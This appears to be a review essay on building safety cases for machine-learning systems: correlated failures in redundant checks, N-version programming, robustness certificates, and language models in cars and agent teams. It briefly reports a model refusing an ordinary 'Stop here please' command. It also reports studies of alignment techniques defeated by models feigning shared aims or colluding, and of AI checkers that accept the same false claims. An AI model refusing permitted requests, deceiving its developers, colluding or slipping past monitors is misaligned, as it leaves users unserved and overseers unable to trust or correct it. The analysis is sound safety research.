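The correlation can also be misleadingly low when one channel fails much more often than the other. Suppose one fails once in 1,000 encounters and the other once in 100, and the worse channel fails every time the better one does. The correlation is only 0.31, but the worse channel prevents none of the better channel's failures. The count of joint failures is easier to interpret.

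Correlation also affects how much redundancy can reduce testing. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that a direct proof of safety would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled pictures. Two independent networks could each have a much higher failure rate, which would reduce the number to about 52 million. With a correlation of 0.01 between the networks, the number would be 37 billion.

### Redundant neural networks

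To see how independent networks are in practice, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (pictures of animals and vehicles). The networks in a pair could match or differ in each of three ways: their training data, their architecture (the arrangement of their layers), and the method for setting their initial values. The researchers repeated each of the eight combinations ten times.

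| | Letters: correlation | Letters: average accuracy | Animals and vehicles: correlation | Animals and vehicles: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Different architecture and initial values | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Everything different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Changing the architecture or the initial values had almost no effect on the correlation. Using separate training data reduced it, but it stayed near 0.6 even for the most diverse pairs, and their average accuracy was lower.

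The researchers also sorted the test pictures into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For the most diverse pairs, the correlation was about 0.25 in the most uncertain group and almost 1 in the most confident group. So in the four-class example, a second camera network would probably help least with the confident misses, which the other camera-based checks also fail to catch.

They then tried training the networks to fail on different inputs by penalising each one for giving a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on the letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3, but partly by making the individual networks worse, as their average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent.

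Adding more networks didn't solve the problem. In a test on the letters, five separately trained networks were all wrong on about 4 per cent of the pictures. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about two or three pictures in a million.

Giving the networks different inputs helped more. The researchers turned three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles and gave each network a flat picture from one angle, as a rough imitation of five sensors. The average correlation fell to about 0.24. The individual networks recognised only 70 to 82 per cent of the digits, but their combined answer was right 89 per cent of the time. Training for independence brought no further improvement.

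These are toy problems, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results don't carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically. Real sensors might do better than five views of the same digit. But the experiments show that training a second network is not enough to get independence. In the best case in these experiments, redundancy would reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

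Proving that two channels fail independently takes about as much testing as proving safety directly. If two equal channels may fail together only once in a million encounters, each may fail once in 1,000, provided the correlation between their failures is no larger than about 0.001. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. By the approximation that Gottschalk and colleagues use, showing at 95 per cent confidence that the correlation is this small takes about 2.7 million encounters, while testing the joint failure rate directly takes 3 million.

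### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem decades before cars used neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The combined system can be very reliable if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

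Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with two or more failures.

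Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which is mathematically correct but can fail with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The programs that failed together often came from different universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the result. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that different people make the same mistakes on the harder parts. The fog in the earlier example has the same effect on two checks.

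In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of the students. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. On one million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The shared failures occurred across agents and across languages, and many came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

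Ron and colleagues also measured how much voting helps despite this. A single program failed 387 times on average in the million tests, while a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times, about a third as often. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. However, if the failures had been independent, an average group would have failed less than once.

Students and coding agents may not be good models for a team that builds safety-critical software. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, raise this objection to the student experiment, but they also list failures in professionally built systems. In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously when it landed in Taipei. The crew lost the automatic brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, and stopped the aircraft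 with the manual brakes about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other known case of this failure.

Ashmore and colleagues found no standard way to measure how much protection a given kind of diversity gives. They also report a study of over 36,000 programs from a programming website, in which using several versions helped less as the individual versions became more reliable. But safety engineers want redundancy most when their components are already good and they need an extremely low failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently at such rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

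### The case for redundancy

Redundancy can still be useful. Knight and Leveson say their result means only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails. The strongest practical argument for redundancy is that a manufacturer can hardly test a driverless car without it.

Werling and colleagues illustrate the saving with a car that has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. After an allowance for the small sample, the estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vote fails if two or more sensors fail, so its failure probability is

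p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This is about one failure in 90,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole system as a closed box, the developers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure. Knowing the design reduces the test data they need by a factor of 100.

The saving depends on the three sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues openly assume "in this first analysis" because the sensors use different physical principles. If a shared cause, such as thick spray from a lorry, defeats two of them once in 10,000 encounters, the failure probability rises to about 11 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the estimate. There is a 90 per cent chance that the 1,000 test encounters would include no such case. BMW's framework has a separate step for analysing dependent performance, and a safety case that uses the factor of 100 needs the results of that step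 as well as the sensor counts.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest a more cautious way to use diversity. They have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than those without, but they doubt that anyone can show how much a particular system gains. Two components that each fail once in 10,000 demands do not necessarily make a system that fails once in 100 million, because some situations are hard for every component. Engineers can detect signs that failures are dependent and can justify modest confidence that they are independent, but they have no feasible way to prove it.

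This approach is modelled on nuclear power stations, which have layers of protection. The control system runs the plant, and a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range. If both fail, a simpler shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety case relies on the shutdown system, which engineers can verify thoroughly. The limitation system is mainly there to reduce the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

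A driverless car could have a similar arrangement. Suppose that its main driving system gets into danger once every 1,000 hours, and that a simple emergency brake fails on at most one in 1,000 such occasions. These two figures support a safety claim of one failure per million hours. If a second, diverse driving system resolves nine in ten of the dangerous situations before the emergency brake acts, passengers experience an emergency stop once every 10,000 hours. If it resolves only half, they experience one every 2,000 hours, but the safety claim still holds because it doesn't depend on the second system. Overestimating the benefit of diversity would therefore make the ride less comfortable than expected, but no less safe than claimed.

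The figure for the emergency brake has to hold for the situations that reach it, which may be harder than average. Terrosi and colleagues found this effect when their monitor lost coverage as the driving network improved. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the last layer to contain no machine learning and be simple enough for conventional verification.

A car's simple radar brake may detect an obstacle straight ahead, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one of many hazards and that sudden braking is a crude response. They consider specialised emergency systems for different conditions, such as one for dense traffic and another for motorways. A second driving system is also a weaker safeguard if it uses the same picture of the surroundings as the first. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, both systems will plan without accounting for that person,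 even if they use different route-planning methods.

### What combining measures costs

False alarms add up as well. Like joint coverage, their joint rate lies between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates. To be cautious, developers should assume the sum for false alarms but count on no more coverage than the best measure provides. If the out-of-distribution detector, the consistency check and the radar comparison cause 3, 2 and 5 needless brakings per 10,000 encounters, the total is between 5 and 10. A car with a limit of 10 has no room for a fourth check, unless it adds enough coverage to justify removing another.

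An alarm must also lead to a safe reaction. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) simulates cars in which both the perception system and the driving policy, the software that decides what the car does, can fail. When the perception system detects a hazard correctly and in time, the remaining accident risk depends entirely on how often the driving policy fails. Because perception failures were rare in the simulation, the policy's failure rate mostly determined the overall accident risk.

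In the four-class example, the measures catch 183.75 of the 200 misses. If the car mishandles 2 per cent of those alarms, for instance by steering towards another person, this adds 3.7 failures per million and raises the total from 17.45 to about 21.1, which is above the target. A better detector of unfamiliar pictures would do little to prevent these added failures. All three measures depend on the same reaction by the car, so that reaction can be a common cause of failure even when the measures are otherwise unrelated.

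The measures can also interfere with each other. Suppose the developers add a tracker that fills in a missing box across short gaps. If the consistency check runs on the tracker's output, where the gaps are already filled, it stops raising alarms about them. This may be harmless while the tracker is right, but the coverage measured without the tracker no longer applies. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a conflict in the other direction, in which the main system has to avoid a safe and efficient manoeuvre because it would set off an oversensitive emergency brake. They conclude that engineers have to design the layers as a whole while preserving the differences that the safety argument depends on.

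The three figures that *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* proposes for judging a monitor also suit a combination of measures. Let S be a score for the safety of what happens after the model's output, and M a score for the progress of the journey. Averaged over the inputs in the operational design domain,

safety gain = S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)

residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)

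availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. In the four-class example, if every missed pedestrian counts equally and the car handles every alarm correctly, the gain is 183.75 per million and the residual hazard is 16.25, before any allowance for unseen causes. Developers can treat the three measures as one monitor, then remove each in turn to see what it contributes.

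The results depend heavily on what S and M count. The researchers tested a simulated car in a scene where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and glare. The car's monitor combined two checks, one for a loss of contrast in the picture and one for boxes that appear implausibly from one frame to the next.

| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
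|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches about three-quarters of detection errors and rarely raises a false alarm, but it prevents only half of the accidents and cuts driving time by 80 per cent. The loss of driving time is partly due to the set-up, because an emergency stop ended the run, whereas a real car could drive on. The accident figure is also rough, because only about eight runs led to an accident without the monitor. Even so, the results show why developers should test a combination of measures on the whole vehicle as well as on labelled pictures.

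An unnecessary alarm can even reduce safety. In another experiment in the same paper, a drone that has lost its position looks for a safe place to land, and a monitor rejects sites that seem dangerous. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a good site could therefore make the landing more dangerous, in which case the safety gain was negative. Adding a check to such a system can make it less safe than using the best single measure alone, so the lower limit on joint coverage no longer guarantees a safer system.

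### What evidence does a combined claim need?

Developers can support a claim most easily if they credit only one measure for each class of insufficiency. They need a lower confidence limit for that measure's coverage and evidence that it still works when the other measures are running. This seems the right starting point because they don't have to address overlap between measures.

If the total is still too high, they can measure the joint coverage of two checks by running both on the same errors and recording which errors each one misses. Separate test reports aren't enough because they don't show the overlap. In the 10 million encounters behind the estimate of unseen causes, the pedestrian detector would miss about 600 pedestrians because of unfamiliar inputs. The out-of-distribution detector would miss about 60 of these and the radar about 120. If their misses were independent, both would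 miss about 12.

Suppose both checks actually miss the same 30 errors. The claim of independence is then clearly wrong, but the pair is still better than either check alone. The 30 errors are 5 per cent of the total, with an upper 95 per cent limit of just under 7 per cent. At that limit, the pair leaves about 4 misses per million for the class, compared with 6 for the best single measure. The developers can use the figure of 4 without explaining why the checks miss the same errors. They should also look at the 30 errors, because a common feature, such as people lying on the road, may call for a separate class and another measure.

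This kind of test needs many errors, so it saves effort only where the developers can test the class directly.

Counting joint misses will probably not reveal very rare shared causes, so the developers also need to look for them in the design. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers search systematically for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. For the car, such a search would cover the training images and labels that two networks share, the power supply, the clock, the sensor mountings and the software that combines the sensor data.

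*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives examples that a list of weather conditions would miss. Frozen frames or delays can corrupt sensor data before the car combines it. A calibration fault, an error in a sensor's assumed position or direction, can put objects in the wrong place while each sensor still appears to work correctly. If the camera's assumed direction is wrong by one degree, a pedestrian 40 metres away appears 70 centimetres to the side. When the car compares camera and radar detections, it may then treat one person as two objects or match the wrong detections.

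Developers can create such faults deliberately, for example by freezing the camera picture, delaying the radar data by a fifth of a second or shifting the calibration by a degree, and see which measures stop working. If one fault disables two measures credited for different classes, the safety case has to include the rate of that fault and show what protects the car while it lasts.

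## Does the method work against deliberate attack and for language models?

The class-by-class sum doesn't allow for an attacker who chooses which fault occurs. It weights each class by how often its errors occur in ordinary driving, just as Burton's acceptance criterion weights each input by its natural frequency. An attacker on the road can choose the fault, as developers do when they freeze a camera picture to see which measures stop working.

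In the four-class example, crediting the best measure in each class leaves 16.25 of 200 misses per million encounters, or about 8 per cent. The share is 2 per cent for dropouts but 30 per cent for degraded images. If an attacker can degrade the images at will, for instance by shining a bright lamp into the lens, the relevant figure is 30 per cent, even though the detector and the radar have not changed.

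The lamp also produces more errors. Degraded images cause only 15 misses per million in ordinary driving, largely because such images are rare. If the lamp made the detector miss someone in every attacked encounter, the system would fail in 300,000 of every million such encounters. With the allowance for unseen causes, the example had 2.55 failures per million to spare, and attacks on more than 8.5 encounters per million would exceed that margin. Nobody has a reliable forecast of how often people will attack cars, and the number could jump once someone publishes a working attack.

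### Averages and worst cases

Even 30 per cent underestimates the share of errors that escape if the attacker can choose the scene. The radar's 70 per cent coverage is an average over all degraded images. An attacker who knows that the radar misses people beside parked vans can wait for a van, and then every error may escape.

Random tests give little protection against such a search. Passing 3,000 encounters without a failure supports the claim that the detector fails in at most one encounter in 1,000. But if a detector fails on one variation in 1,000, an attacker who can try 3,000 independent variations has a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure, and may be able to repeat it indefinitely.

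A claim about a class under attack therefore has to cover everything the attacker can do:

for all x in class k and all x′ ∈ B(x): G(x′, M(x′))

Here x is an ordinary input, B(x) is the set of inputs the attacker could turn it into, and G is the guarantee from the safety contract. Developers gave up on proving that contract for every input, so they may have to settle for a weaker claim:

P( G(x′, M(x′)) for all x′ ∈ B(x) ) ≥ target

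The probability is over ordinary inputs x from class k. This claim averages over scenes but takes the worst case over changes to each scene, so it suits an attacker who can alter a scene but can't choose which one the system sees. In both versions, the developers have to define B(x), for example by the largest sticker or the brightest lamp they expect. They also have to decide which classes an attacker could produce.

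### What a robustness certificate guarantees

For small changes to a picture, a mathematical proof called a robustness certificate can sometimes replace the search for attacks. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines a network with answer f(x) as robust at a point x if f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ in B(x), the set of inputs near x. The certificate proves that this holds for changes up to a stated size.

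One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. If the sign of a score f(x) decides between two answers, and the score can change by at most K per unit of change in the picture, then no change smaller than |f(x)|/K can reverse the answer. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built large networks with K = 1.

Another way, randomized smoothing, works with almost any network. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes the most common answer. The certified size is

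r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on how often the most common answer occurs, p₂ is an upper limit for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.64. Because p₁ and p₂ come from sampling, this guarantee holds with high probability, while the one from a limited K is certain.

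Hu and colleagues tested their largest networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a separate network for each size of change.

| Certified size of change | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could shift every value in a colour picture 224 pixels square by about two-thirds of one brightness step out of 255, which nobody would see. A sticker 20 pixels square that changes each value by half its range has a size of about 17, so these certificates would not protect against it.

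The right-hand column is still the kind of evidence the weaker claim needs. It gives a lower limit on accuracy under any attack of that size, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and developers could measure this limit separately for each error class. The guarantee comes with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, and a safety case would have to include those extra errors.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users expect too much of certificates. A certificate gives a distance within which changes to the picture can't change the network's answer, whether or not that answer is right. The answer "no pedestrian" can be certified while a man stands in the road, and so can the answer to a picture that an attacker has already altered. A network that gives the same answer to every picture would get a certificate for each one. On the road, where there are no labels,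 a certificate can't show that the detector is correct.

Certificates also depend on how one measures change. Turning or shifting a picture slightly can alter many colour values by large amounts, so the usual certificates are unlikely to cover such changes. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search for a successful attack. They accept that certificates can improve security somewhat, but fear that developers will become complacent. For the pedestrian detector, certificates seem useful as test evidence about tiny changes, but the developers would still need a separate argument for lamps and stickers.

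### Language models in vehicles

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and it can follow instructions in ordinary words. Some experimental cars use one to turn a spoken request into a driving command. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examined what a safety case for such a feature would need.

They divide the work between the company that trains the model ("upstream") and the carmaker that builds it into a vehicle ("downstream"). The upstream company controls the training data and general tendencies, such as when the model refuses a request. The carmaker chooses the model, writes its instructions, adds checks and tests the whole vehicle. A carmaker that trains its own pedestrian detector can add pictures of wheelchair users to the training data. It usually can't add training data to a language model it buys, so it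 depends more on run-time measures.

The example argument concerns one hazard, delayed steering, and splits it by cause. The model may respond too slowly, which ISO 21448 covers, or it may fail to do what the driver reasonably wants, which ISO/PAS 8800 treats as a problem of value alignment. For slow responses, the carmaker needs evidence about the computing hardware, the choice of model, and continued testing and monitoring. For alignment, the carmaker needs evidence from selecting the model, evaluating it and restricting what it can do.

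Feakins and colleagues judge both branches incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 covers value alignment in only a few short sections, which suggest adversarial tests, robustness tests, an ethical framework, written values and reward modelling (training the model on ratings of its answers). Reward modelling takes a lot of resources, and mostly only the provider can do it. Written instructions have had some success elsewhere, but nobody has shown that they work in safety-critical vehicles. It is also unclear how a run-time monitor for alignment would work.

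To get some evidence, they ran Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a program transcribes the driver's speech and a language model picks a script to operate the car. They spoke the same 30 commands to each of four models.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 60% |
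| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105 s | 63% |

At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and almost 1.5 kilometres in 105 seconds. A faster language model would solve only part of the problem, because transcription alone took more than a second on average. The keyword rules mapped "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane, so a model's answer could differ from theirs and be correct. The last column therefore doesn't measure accuracy.

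Feakins and colleagues treat refusals, actions based on badly garbled speech, the wrong type of manoeuvre and very long delays as separate hazardous failures. In one run, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In another, the driver asked to slow down and move right, but the transcription was empty and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to move left.

These would make reasonable error classes, since each needs a different safeguard. A fixed rule could carry out "stop" without consulting the language model, a time limit could cancel late commands, and a check could reject empty transcripts. None of these would catch a model that received the correct request but chose the wrong lane. Thirty commands are far too few to estimate an error rate for any class, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, and newer models will have different delays. But the car has only a short list of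 scripts, so developers could collect the missing data.

### When the task is open-ended

A general-purpose assistant has no such list. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that older safety cases relied on known failure modes and stable designs, whereas developers discover much of what a large model can do only after training it. The provider may also change the model without telling the company that built a product on it, so coverage measured on the old version might no longer apply.

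Lee and colleagues sort the parts of the safety argument instead of the errors. A claim can be about a property, a constraint or a capability, for example that the model cannot carry out a certain harmful task. The argument for it can demonstrate the claim directly, compare the system with another, explain a cause, weigh risks or appeal to norms. They then combine these parts into reusable templates for recurring problems, such as updating the model or deciding whether a risk is below a threshold.

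They expect the categories to overlap and consider this legitimate. Overlap is fine for organising an argument, but it means failure rates can't be added up across categories, because some failures would be counted twice. For example, if an assistant gives dangerous instructions to a user who poses as a chemist, the failure may count against both a constraint and a claim about capability.

Many open-ended tasks also lack a correct answer to test against. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to software that helps a government evaluate tenders. If the software and a human panel rank two bids differently, there may be no label to show which ranking was wrong, so developers can measure disagreement but not error. Developers can still argue that the software is no worse than the existing process. That claim can be useful, but how much it reassures depends on how good the existing process is.

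Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the difficulty to the variety of uses, because the hazards of a general-purpose model depend on what people do with it, and a built-in safeguard rarely has that information. When a user asks for a text to be rewritten, for example, the safeguard can't distinguish someone writing in a second language from a plagiarist. They conclude that general rules can't provide assurance by themselves, though developers might use them to add controls for a specific application.

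### Do the safeguards fail together?

Developers of language models often plan to stack several imperfect safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of stacking depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, all ten fail in one case in ten billion when their failures are independent, but in 10 per cent of cases when they always fail together.

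They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and asked which of seven conditions might defeat each one:

- developers are unwilling to pay the technique's cost;
- AI capabilities grow very far or very suddenly;
- the model learns early to pretend that it shares its developers' aims;
- AI systems collude;
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes the model misbehave broadly;
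- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | A model rates answers against written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
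| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker models, and a stronger one learns from the results | 2 | 0 |

Every condition that may defeat human feedback may also defeat AI feedback, so adding AI feedback covers no new condition. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because the only condition that clearly threatens both is behaviour that doesn't carry over from training. That condition threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

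The same reasoning divides error classes between a radar and a consistency check, but here it is applied without the rates. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and a mark against a technique means only that it has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Two techniques with the same marks could still fail on different occasions. Some of the marking is also debatable. For example, iterated amplification has no mark against it for deception or collusion, although Dung and Mai write elsewhere in the paper that it may be prone to both.

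In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. The average was 60 per cent for 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. For 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 for guessing. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models also tended to overrate less accurate models when grading them, because they accepted mistakes they shared.

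These percentages don't show how often two models are wrong on the same question, but an older result gives some idea. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. Even if each model had been wrong 60 per cent of the time, there would almost certainly have been no such question if their errors were independent. Some of the 160 may have been marked against a wrong answer.

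Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim, the failure that matters most when one model checks another. They paired 15 models and had each judge fixed statements from five datasets. The share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted was about 13 per cent for written answers and 9 per cent for probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes were more accurate than the written answers, but their errors were at least as correlated across models.

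Developers often choose a checker from a different model family, hoping it will make different mistakes. With one kind of probe, this lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The formula for two channels that fail together shows why the gain is small. If two checkers each accept 20 per cent of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, whereas halving one checker's error rate reduces it to 6.3 per cent. Developers may therefore reduce joint errors more by choosing a more accurate checker than by choosing one from a different family.

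Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave the models pairs of statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, so the rate of such cases is a lower limit on the rate of shared errors. This limit can be far below the actual rate, because the method misses cases where both models accept only the false statement, since those answers are consistent with each other.

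### Agents that review each other

Language models working in a team can correct each other, which might make the team safer than one model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out tasks. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

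The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They used five Claude models and ran most combinations about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the two least capable models.

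Reviews did not reliably close the gap, whether the programmers reviewed each other, the manager reviewed everyone or each programmer had a separate reviewer. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. A group chat helped with some models. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's code.

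The likely reason is that no agent treated the finished system as its responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The analysis can't prove that they caused it, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them.

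In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours explained only 16 per cent of the gap, and that result could have been due to chance. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on this task, at 3 points. A team's result on one task is therefore a poor guide to its result on another. The evidence is also limited because all the models came from a single company.

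A safety case should have a separate class for failures in which the parts work but the whole program misses patients. Eight reviewers who each check one part may miss almost all of these failures, however many mistakes they catch in the parts.

### How stable is the list?

The sepsis result is a good argument for keeping the class-by-class method. Counting the mistakes that reviewers caught would have made the team look well protected, and the researchers saw the problem only when they looked at one kind of failure by itself. The comparisons of models that check each other also support the method, since high overall agreement can hide false statements that both models accept.

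Critics can reply that the researchers had fixed the task in advance. Users of a general assistant keep inventing new tasks, and attackers look for failures outside the listed classes. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of failures with unseen causes gives some idea of how much this matters. It was 0.6 per cent for the pedestrian detector. If an assistant's record of 2,000 failures had 300 causes that appeared only once, the estimate would be 15 per cent, and even perfect coverage of every listed class would not prevent those failures. The estimate would be too low under attack, because it assumes that future failures come from the same source as past ones.

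The critics therefore seem right about general-purpose models. A list of classes can guide testing of these models but can't support a total failure rate. The method is more likely to work when a developer chooses a specific application and limits what the model can do, as with a car that accepts only a few scripts. Even then, the developer has to repeat the measurements whenever the provider changes the model, and needs a separate worst-case claim for any class that an attacker can trigger.
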